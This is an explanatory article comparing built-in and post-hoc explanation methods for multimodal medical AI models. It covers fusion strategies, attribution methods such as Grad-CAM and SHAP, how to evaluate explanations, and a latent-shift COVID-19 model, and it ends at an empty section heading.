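# Built-in and Post-hoc Explanations in Multimodal Medical AI

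## Explanations built into a model and explanations added afterwards

Multimodal medical AI is software that makes predictions about a patient from several types of data at once, such as a scan, blood tests and a doctor's note. Many of these models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of arithmetic. A computer adjusts the settings of this arithmetic, called weights, on past cases until the outputs match the recorded diagnoses. Nobody can tell the reason for a prediction by reading the weights, so developers either design the model to produce an explanation with each prediction or apply a separate explanation method to a finished model.

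A fictional 68-year-old woman comes to hospital short of breath. Staff take a chest X-ray and measure three things in her blood: BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain; creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; and haemoglobin, which carries oxygen. A model uses the X-ray and blood results to estimate a probability of 0.80 that she has an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). Her doctor wants to know why. *Review of multimodal machine learning approaches in healthcare* (2024) describes a real model of this kind, which predicts cardiomegaly from laboratory results, vital signs, demographic details and features of the image.

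### From raw data to one prediction

Each type of data about the patient is a modality, so her X-ray is one modality and her table of laboratory values is another. The X-ray might have a million pixels and the table only three numbers, so a network usually begins by converting them to a comparable form. A separate encoder for each modality compresses the input into a latent code, a list of numbers that the later parts of the network use in place of the raw data. The space of all such lists is the latent space. *T-MoXAI* (Inha, Vali and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the outcome of fertility treatment from ultrasound images and clinical measurements. The model turns each image into 512 numbers and each row of measurements into another 512. A doctor cannot look up what any of these numbers means.

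Fusion combines the modalities. Early fusion does this at or near the input. For example, a developer might measure the width of the heart on the X-ray, put that figure in a row with the three blood values, and train a single model on rows of four numbers. In intermediate fusion, each encoder first produces a latent code for its modality. The network then joins the codes, and further layers turn the joined code into a prediction. Training sends corrections back through the whole network, so the encoders learn too. Adjusting all parts together against one combined objective is called joint training.

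Late fusion uses separate models and merges only their predictions. If an X-ray model gives the patient 0.90, a blood model gives 0.60, and the X-ray model counts twice as much, the result is 0.80. Anyone can see what each modality contributed, but the models cannot use each other's data. For example, a heart can look wide just because the patient was lying down for the X-ray. A normal BNP would be a good reason to discount the width, but a weighted average cannot make that correction.

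*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (Rugolon, Randl and colleagues, 2026) compared all three strategies on the same patients. It used laboratory results, prescriptions and clinical notes from a Stockholm hospital, but no images, to predict one month ahead whether a cancer would spread. For breast cancer, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect model, was 0.678 with early fusion, 0.822 with late fusion and 0.845 with intermediate fusion. Early fusion was at a disadvantage because it left out the notes, and a model that used only the notes scored 0.799. The difference between intermediate and late fusion is based on about 150 validation patients, and for lung cancer the notes alone (0.829) beat intermediate fusion (0.819). Even so, intermediate fusion is the usual choice in medicine. *Challenges and proposed solutions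 in modeling multimodal medical data* (2025), a systematic review, counted 39 studies that used it, more than all other strategies combined.

### Two things that people call a shared latent space

Rugolon and colleagues concatenate the codes of their modalities and call the result a "unified latent space". Other researchers use almost the same term for a quite different kind of space, and an explanation that works in one may make no sense in the other. Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017) distinguish the two as joint and coordinated representations in *Multimodal Machine Learning*.

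In a joint representation, the network computes one code from all the modalities, x = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and is trained to make that code useful for a prediction. The patient's X-ray and blood values would be combined into one list of numbers, optimized only for predicting an enlarged heart. This works best when every modality is available for every patient.

In a coordinated representation each modality keeps its own code, and training makes matching codes similar. The usual medical pair is an X-ray and the radiologist's report on it. *Improving Zero-Shot Detection of Low Prevalence Chest Pathologies* (2023) describes a typical set-up, in which an image encoder and a text encoder are trained with a contrastive objective. This objective makes the codes close when the X-ray and the report belong together and far apart when they do not. After training, the X-ray can be used without a report. *Non-Contrastive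 Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) matches codes using a different training objective, and tests for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) by comparing the image code with the codes of two phrases, "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis". The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers after both codes are scaled to length one.

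The woman's X-ray could go through the same procedure with the phrases "cardiomegaly" and "no cardiomegaly". The procedure would not use her blood values unless someone had trained a third encoder to match them. However, one can compare any point in a matched space with a phrase, while a point in a joined space has meaning only through the prediction that later layers make from it.

### When and how the explanation arises

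*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines the two kinds of explanation by how they are produced. A built-in (or intrinsic) explanation comes from a part of the model designed to produce it along with the prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training to a model that was designed without regard for explanation.

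The simplest built-in explanation comes from a model that adds up points. Suppose it starts every patient at −1.0, then gives this patient +1.6 for the width of her heart, +0.9 for BNP, −0.1 for creatinine and nothing for haemoglobin. The total of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.80 on the logistic scale such models use. The list of points is both the explanation and the entire calculation. A large network could also give this patient 0.80, and a post-hoc method could then produce a similar-looking list, but that list would be a summary of the network rather than the network's own calculation.

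*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test for built-in explanations, requiring the interpretable component to be part of the computation, so that changing it changes the output. The points pass this test, but a common kind of medical model, which has an additional module that writes a sentence of justification, does not. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) puts such modules in a separate category and distinguishes those trained together with the predictor from those that developers add later. A module trained with the predictor is built-in in the broad sense that the model is designed to produce the sentence. But if the prediction does not draw on the sentence, deleting it leaves the 0.80 unchanged. Advocates of built-in explanations consider them more trustworthy, but whether they are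 depends largely on which sense of "built-in" a paper is using.

Attention weights are even harder to classify as built-in or post-hoc. Attention is a step in which a network multiplies several codes by weights that sum to one and adds up the results. In our example, the weights might be 0.7 for the X-ray and 0.3 for the blood values. These weights are on the computation path, so they look built-in, and Inha and colleagues call attention a form of intrinsic interpretability. But Madsen and colleagues point out that the weights apply to intermediate codes, and earlier layers may already have mixed the inputs, so that the "X-ray" code carries information from the blood tests. Inha and colleagues also score each modality by averaging attention weights over all the layers of their network and all the parallel attention units within them. They compute this average afterwards from built-in weights,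 and the network never uses it. In sorting the literature, Rodis and colleagues list attention methods as intrinsic, as post-hoc and as separate modules.

Some networks with built-in explanations also blur the line between built-in and post-hoc explanation. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes a network that computes its output as f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x), where each h is a feature that a person can interpret and each θ is the relevance of that feature for this particular input. Without a constraint, the relevance scores could have little to do with how the prediction responds to the features. Training therefore penalizes scores that depart from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. Many post-hoc methods also use gradients. In a well-trained network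 of this kind, a post-hoc gradient should nearly match the built-in scores, so it makes little difference whether the explanation is called built-in or post-hoc.

### Four post-hoc methods

Most post-hoc methods in medical imaging are attribution methods, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The scores form a heatmap, or saliency map, when drawn over the image. Four methods recur in the medical literature.

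Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, a type of image network. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of coarse maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a blurry heatmap, only 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks the paper used, which software then stretches over the X-ray.

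Integrated gradients, the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, usually a black picture for images, to the real input. It adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's total by that pixel's difference from the baseline. The resulting scores sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the black one.

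*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME. The method makes many altered copies of the input, for instance with patches of an image greyed out, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. The few largest weights are the explanation. In the paper's flu example, sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

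*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among players. SHAP adds the model's input features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. For example, a model might output 0.20 with no information about the patient, 0.50 with only the X-ray, 0.40 with only the blood values, and 0.80 with both. The X-ray adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so it receives 0.35. The blood values receive 0.25, and the two add up to the total rise of 0.60.

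These methods can disagree even about a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the 1, because it alone limits the result. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the result stays at zero if either input is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". A doctor with two different heatmaps for one X-ray therefore cannot assume that one of the methods has malfunctioned.

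### Faithful, plausible and stable

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drove the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to the person reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two must be kept distinct, since an explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose the hospital X-rays its bedridden patients with a portable machine that prints a marker in the corner of the image. Many of those patients have enlarged hearts, so the network has learned to rely on the marker. The marker is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The on-screen explanation is "wide heart shadow, raised BNP", and the doctor, who sees both, agrees. An engineer then runs an occlusion test, hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes.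 Covering the heart lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.78, while covering the marker lowers it to 0.35. The explanation was plausible but unfaithful, and the doctor's agreement could not have revealed this because she compared the explanation with the patient, not with the network.

An explanation that is faithful but implausible can be more useful than the reverse. For one correct prediction in the fertility study, Grad-CAM highlighted areas of the ultrasound outside the main anatomical structures. Inha and colleagues suggest that the model may have been using context or image artefacts. Clinicians would find such a heatmap implausible, but if it is faithful, it reveals a fault in the model. Whether it is faithful remains unknown. Inha and colleagues did test their scores for which clinic visits mattered. Hiding the three highest-scoring visits lowered the model's AUC (its ability to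 rank successes above failures, where 0.5 is chance) by 0.042, compared with 0.027 for three random visits. This modestly supports the ranking of visits but doesn't test the heatmap.

Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly because they have no readable record of the network's reasoning to compare with the explanation. They use indirect tests instead, such as the occlusion test, but these have their own flaws. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that blanking out a patch may produce an image unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop merely because the image is strange. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, judged for a given model and type of input. They also hold that models with built-in explanations have to pass the same tests as post-hoc methods.

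Stability is easier to check. An explanation method is stable if similar inputs receive similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola formalise this by requiring that, near any given input, the relevance scores change by at most a constant times the change in the features. If the patient has a second, nearly identical X-ray a minute later and the model outputs 0.79, the heatmap should not jump from the heart to the shoulder. A jump is evidence against faithfulness, on the reasonable assumption that the network did much the same thing both times. But stability does not establish faithfulness, because a method that coloured in the heart on every X-ray would be perfectly stable and usually plausible while carrying no information about the model.

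### Overlap score and hit rate

Studies often score a medical heatmap by comparing it with an outline a radiologist has drawn. The overlap score, or IoU (intersection over union), is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. A heatmap has no edge, so someone must first choose a cut-off. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when they turned their heatmaps into boxes. Suppose the radiologist's outline of the heart covers 200 squares of the image, the heatmap after the cut-off covers 150, and 100 squares belong to both. Together they cover 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 squares, so the overlap score is 100/250 = 0.40.

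The hit rate needs no cut-off because it uses only the heatmap's highest point, counting a hit if that point falls inside the outline. If this happens for 35 of 50 patients, the hit rate is 0.70. The two measures can differ widely. A heatmap of ten squares, all inside the heart, counts as a hit, but its overlap score is 10/200 = 0.05.

Both numbers are higher when an explanation is closer to what an expert expects, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) identifies as a common way of measuring plausibility. A faithful heatmap for the network that relied on the portable machine's marker would highlight the corner of the X-ray and score zero on both.

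## The argument for building explanations into the model

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. Her paper, which reached its final journal form in 2019, concerns decisions such as parole and medical diagnosis. By a black box she means a model that people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Her argument has five premises:

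1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that approximates the first.
2. An approximation is wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where.
3. In medicine, a wrong explanation can do harm.
4. A built-in explanation is part of the model's own computation, so it cannot misdescribe that computation.
5. An interpretable model need not be less accurate.

She concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She also suggests a rule against deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

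The first two premises rest on the claim that an explanation must differ from the black box somewhere. If it matched everywhere, it would be equivalent to the black box and could replace it, yet people keep the original. Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. In a hospital that explains 200 predictions a day, that would mean 20 bad explanations, and nothing would identify them.

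A simple model can also match another model's outputs for different reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

Wrong explanations can do harm. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cites an experiment in which readers performed worse when shown deliberately incorrect computer marks. The harm depends on who uses the explanation. An engineer looking for faults can check a misleading heatmap against ten others, but a doctor assessing a single patient has only one to look at.

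### Explanations that are exact but uninformative

Rudin's dilemma leaves out explanations that are true but partial. In the earlier example, "Covering the marker lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.35" is exactly right, though it reproduces almost nothing of the network. Some attributions are also exact. LIME fits a second, approximate model, but SHAP, computed in full, gives the model's true Shapley values. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) grant this in *The Attribution Impossibility*, though they criticise how people use the method. For one common type of image network, a heatmap can also be an exact rearrangement of the diagnosis score, as Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

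An explanation can be exact but uninformative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other cases, beyond what the prediction itself reveals. For tabular data, they prove that correct SHAP values are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, however deep, but become informative when the tree is shallow. Gradients are likewise uninformative for an arbitrary smooth function, but informative if the function is known to change gently.

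Günther and colleagues suspect that post-hoc explanations can be useful for every case only when the model is already simple. This is a better premise for Rudin's argument than her own, because it doesn't require the explanation to be wrong.

### Heatmaps of randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether common heatmaps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that describes the network should change.

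The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation one. Heatmaps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained model.

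Integrated gradients heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the network's layers, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, became unrelated to the originals almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the outline survived because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. Someone who judged the heatmaps by eye could easily miss that the network had been randomised.

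In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. The medical equivalent, in their example, would be a method that gave the same explanations after someone had randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans.

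These results count against particular methods, not against post-hoc explanation in general. Grad-CAM, which medical imaging papers use more often than the other methods tested, passed. It passed again on chest X-rays in 2026, when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last layer of two networks and found almost no correlation between the old and new heatmaps (0.030 for one network and −0.125 for the other). But passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the network's weights. The heatmap can still attribute the prediction to the wrong part of the image. Researchers can also run this test on built-in explanations, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the built-in heatmaps of its image classifier changed substantially under randomisation.

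### Removing the important pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether heatmaps find the pixels that matter. Their remove-and-retrain benchmark uses heatmaps to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top-ranked share with a uniform average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the new network should do badly.

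The main weakness of the occlusion test is that the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. Retraining the network on altered images addresses this. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network was right 76.68% of the time. After Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network.

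In tests that retrained the model after removing pixels, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels on all three image datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better than random. In a smaller version of the benchmark in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did well, but removing 70% of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients caused no loss of accuracy.

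Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the benchmark. It evaluates a new network rather than the one that produced the heatmap, and redundant information can mask an important feature. Suppose the hospital's network relies on the portable machine's marker, and a faithful heatmap highlights it. If researchers remove the marker from every image and retrain the network, it will learn to measure the heart instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The faithful heatmap would then score poorly.

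The other weakness is that the benchmark rewards blurry heatmaps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps, which cannot add any information about the network, and the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing 70% of a bird photograph as one random block cut accuracy to 0.17, compared with 0.68 when the same number of pixels were scattered. Some of Grad-CAM's success may therefore come from its coarse blobs, and smoothing the 2021 paper's own method brought it level with Grad-CAM. The preference for blur is a less convincing explanation for the poor scores of gradients and integrated gradients, since they lost to scattered random pixels, which are hardly blurry.

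### What the impossibility theorems assume

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a reference set, called the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

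Consider a model that uses only BNP. Completeness requires the BNP score to equal the model's output at the patient's value minus its output at the baseline. Suppose model A gives 0.30 at the baseline and 0.70 at the patient's value, where its curve is still rising. Model B gives the same two outputs, but its curve peaks slightly below the patient's value and is falling by the time it reaches it. BNP scores +0.40 in both. A slightly lower BNP would reduce the estimated risk in model A and increase it in model B, but the patient's doctor cannot tell from the score which model is in use.

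The main theorem generalises this to any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near the patient's value. If a rule tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone, its sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1, which is what guessing achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that relied on a common reading of SHAP scores, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. The theorem rules out that inference unless one knows more about the model.

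The theorem needs assumptions about the data and the model:

- The feature must be able to vary around the patient's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. A black reference image normally meets this condition.
- The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the patient and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks qualify, but linear models don't, and for them most attribution methods give the right answer.

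Plain gradients fall outside the theorem, and they correctly show how the output responds to a very small change.

The theorem also concerns the worst case, and networks trained in practice might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The images were small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, and each feature was a single pixel, so the result may not apply to whole regions of an X-ray.

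As a remedy, they recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times with altered inputs. For example, they estimate that finding out whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output would take about 20,000 runs, provided the output cannot jump abruptly. This is a post-hoc method that works on any model, so it doesn't favour Rudin. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) offers a different solution, which gives up completeness and keeps linearity.

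The BNP example also applies to the built-in list of points from the earlier section. A score of +0.9 for BNP doesn't show which way the curve slopes at her value. The advantage of the points model is that its developer can print the whole curve.

### Built-in explanations that nobody can read

A built-in explanation is part of the model's computation almost by definition, but that does not mean a clinician can understand it. Suppose a network's last step is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in its latent code. The list of 512 contributions is exact, but it might show only that the 212th number added 0.9 to the patient's score.

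Rudin would not call that network interpretable, since she requires a model's form to be useful to someone or to follow what experts know about the subject. Her own example for images is less clear-cut. Her colleagues built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, called prototypes, and add up the weighted similarities. Such a network classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training images. The network does use this sum to decide, but it also learns its own measure of similarity, and the heatmap does not show whether two throats match because of their colour, their texture or a feature birdwatchers would not notice.

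The gap is wider in multimodal models. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, cite Rudin's argument in support of a model that diagnoses brain disorders from several types of data. Its final probability is an exact weighted sum of the outputs of several branches. Some of these branches each read one modality's features. But as with attention weights, earlier layers have mixed the modalities, so a contribution credited to the brain scan may partly come from the genetic data. When a modality is missing, the model generates a substitute from the others, though it labels the substitute as generated and learns how much to rely on it. Wan and colleagues checked their scores against Shapley-based rankings from separately trained classifiers, so they used a post-hoc method to support a built-in one.

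Other built-in designs have their own weaknesses. A model that selects its own evidence can encode the answer in that selection, and a model that bases its predictions on clinical concepts can use concept scores that carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

Built-in explanations can also change when a developer retrains the model. Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The problem is most extreme for Lasso, a method that produces the kind of short, readable formula Rudin recommends, because it can give all the weight to one of two correlated features and none to the other. If BNP and heart width rise together, one version of the formula might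 include only BNP and the next only heart width. Each would faithfully explain its own model. Rudin accepts that many models can fit the same data about equally well, and sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the one they understand.

### Whether accuracy suffers

Rudin's evidence that interpretable models need not be less accurate comes mostly from tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Inspecting a readable model helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. On records from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. For images, she reports that the prototype networks were about as accurate as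 the black boxes her colleagues derived them from.

She also offers a general reason to expect this. In most fields, the data permit a large set of models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This makes a simple model worth looking for, though one may not exist, and she acknowledges that such models can be hard to find. Building them takes expert knowledge and heavy computation, and many organisations have no staff trained to do it.

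The evidence therefore covers blood results better than X-rays. The model by Wan and colleagues was more accurate than six rivals on data about Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, but it differed from them in how it handled missing data. A fair test of whether the explanatory part reduces accuracy would compare the same model with and without it.

By 2021, the FDA had cleared many devices that use black-box models. Requiring an explanation for those devices means requiring a post-hoc one. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* that year by Boris Babic and his co-authors, opposed such a requirement, arguing that post-hoc explanations give doctors a false impression of understanding. Post-hoc methods still allow outsiders to look for faults. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, and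 she thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc methods but draw a different conclusion. They argue that, for individual patients, current methods are unlikely to deliver the hoped-for benefits of explanations (health workers' trust, transparent decisions and less bias) and may give false reassurance. They recommend rigorous validation rather than a different kind of model. This means testing the model's accuracy on new patients, including patients from other hospitals.

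Rudin gives an example of how a heatmap can be falsely reassuring. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She explains that heatmaps show which part of an image a network focuses on, but not what it does with that part.

In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues directly tested the worry about individual patients. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and ran them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, making 303,768 decisions with each network. They then checked whether a positive finding was more likely to be correct when the heatmap was concentrated on the chest. For one network at the original hospital, this measure separated right from wrong findings with an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than chance. The network's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the decision threshold,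 reached 0.646. Adding the heatmap measure to confidence raised the AUC by no more than 0.011 at any site. The heatmap measure is crude because it captures only whether the heat falls on the chest, not whether it falls on the disease.

In the same study, one network detected only 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, down from 42.4% at the original hospital. It still ranked patients well, but the threshold for raising an alarm had not transferred. Validation on patients with known diagnoses revealed this problem without a heatmap.

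Validation has limits too. It measures average performance, so a doctor who knows that about half of a model's positive findings are correct still doesn't know whether her patient's finding is one of them. Validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital tested. If they all use portable machines for their sickest patients, a network that relies on the portable-machine marker in the image will pass. An occlusion test would be a better way to catch this shortcut.

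Recent replies to Ghassemi and colleagues tend to treat the explanation as something to validate. Lago and colleagues propose that developers publish a scorecard for each explanation method, covering its consistency on similar inputs, its plausibility, its faithfulness and its effect on users' performance. They tried parts of the scorecard on two heatmap methods, using synthetic breast X-rays with exactly known lesion positions. The heatmaps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, even while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a more modest safeguard, reporting every heatmap with its assumptions, such as the choice of baseline.

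In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) object on behalf of patients rather than doctors. They argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests, and neither a scorecard nor a list of assumptions would be much help to a patient who wants to know why a model flagged her.

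## A COVID-19 model that explains itself by shifting its latent code

In *Multimodal Explainability via Latent Shift applied to COVID-19 stratification* (2022; final version in *Pattern Recognition*, 2024), Guarrasi, Tronchin and colleagues in Rome built a model that predicts from a chest X-ray and a table of clinical data whether a patient admitted with COVID-19 will become severely ill. For each patient, the model uses a counterfactual to produce an importance score for each modality and a map of the clinical variables and image regions that mattered. The researchers compared these built-in explanations with three post-hoc methods on the same patients.

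### Explaining a prediction by changing it

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to differ for the model to give another answer. For the woman with the suspected enlarged heart, the explanation might be that the model would have given 0.45 instead of 0.80 if her heart shadow had been narrower and her BNP half as high. The altered input should stay close to the original and still be plausible for a real patient.

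That is hard to achieve with images. A developer could follow the gradient and nudge every pixel in the direction that lowers the output, but with a neural network this usually adds a faint speckle that flips the prediction and that no person can see. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, avoid the speckle by using an autoencoder. An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the input from the latent code. Their method, latent shift, changes the code instead of the pixels:

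z′ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Here z is the code of the X-ray, D is the decoder, f is the classifier, and λ sets how far to move. The decoder turns the shifted code z′ into a new X-ray. Since it has only learned to generate chest X-rays, the image tends to change in ways that chest X-rays differ from one another, such as the size of the heart. Several values of λ give the frames of a short video in which the sign of disease fades.

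Cohen and colleagues train the autoencoder and the classifier separately, so their version is a post-hoc method that works on any classifier with gradients. It did well on the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. As the classifier's layers were randomised, its heatmap lost its resemblance to the original faster than those from plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients.

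They also showed two radiologists 240 positive predictions, half of them false alarms, once with heatmaps from those three older methods and once with latent shift. On a five-point scale, the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 higher with latent shift. Their confidence in false alarms, which should have fallen, rose by 0.04, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the videos exposed mistakes. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same study, describes a network that confused a port (an implanted device for giving drugs) with a mass, which was clear because the port shrank in the video.

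### Two autoencoders and one classifier

Guarrasi and colleagues apply latent shift to two modalities. One autoencoder compresses 34 clinical variables into a code of 8 numbers. The other compresses the X-ray, cropped to the lungs and resized to 224 by 224 pixels, into a code of 4,608 numbers. A classifier takes the joined codes, 4,616 numbers in all, and outputs the probabilities of mild and severe COVID-19. Each autoencoder's decoder rebuilds its input from its own code. The researchers train all these parts together.

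Training minimises one combined objective:

L = a × (table error) + b × (image error) + c × (classification error)

The table and image errors are the mean squared differences between each input and its reconstruction. The classification error is large when the model gives the true outcome a low probability. The weights a, b and c change over three stages:

1. Only the table autoencoder learns (a = 1, b = 0, c = 0).
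2. Only the image autoencoder learns (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0). It starts from weights learned on 674,525 other chest X-rays.
3. Everything learns together (a = b = c = 1).

The classifier therefore starts from codes that already summarise the data. When Guarrasi and colleagues skipped the first two stages, accuracy fell from 76.75% to 70.38% and the image error rose from 0.03 to 0.07.

The model has decoders so that it can explain its predictions. A network trained only to classify could discard everything in the X-ray that doesn't help the prediction, and then no decoder could turn a shifted latent code back into a recognisable X-ray.

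### How the shift produces the scores

Call the joined code h and the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to that code g. The shifted code is

h′ = h − λg

The search starts at λ = 0 and raises λ by 10 at a time until the predicted class flips. The gradient comes from the patient's original code and stays fixed, so the code moves in a straight line.

The importance of a modality is the average distance that the numbers in its code have moved. Writing hₜ for the 8 table numbers and hᵢ for the 4,608 image numbers:

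Δₜ = (sum of |hₜ − hₜ′|) / 8

Δᵢ = (sum of |hᵢ − hᵢ′|) / 4,608

The importance of each pixel and each clinical variable is the absolute difference between the decoders' reconstructions of it from h and from h′.

The modality scores can be simplified. Since h − h′ equals λg, each number in the code has moved by λ times its own gradient. It follows that

Δₜ = λ × (average of |gₜ|) and Δᵢ = λ × (average of |gᵢ|)

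where gₜ and gᵢ are the parts of the gradient that belong to the table and the image. Both scores contain the same λ, which cancels when one compares them. Which modality scores higher, and by what factor, is therefore fixed before the search begins. The search for a counterfactual adds nothing to that comparison, and the modality score is a gradient attribution on the latent code instead of on the pixels.

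Suppose a much smaller network has a table code of two numbers and an image code of four, and gives a patient a 0.515 probability of severe illness. The gradient is (0.02, −0.01) for the table code and (0.01, 0, 0.002, 0) for the image code. Each increase of 10 in λ lowers the probability by about 0.006, so the prediction flips at λ = 30. By then the table numbers have moved by 0.6 and 0.3, an average of 0.45, and the image numbers by 0.3, 0, 0.06 and 0, an average of 0.09. By this measure, the table is five times as important as the X-ray.

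### The same predictions with different scores

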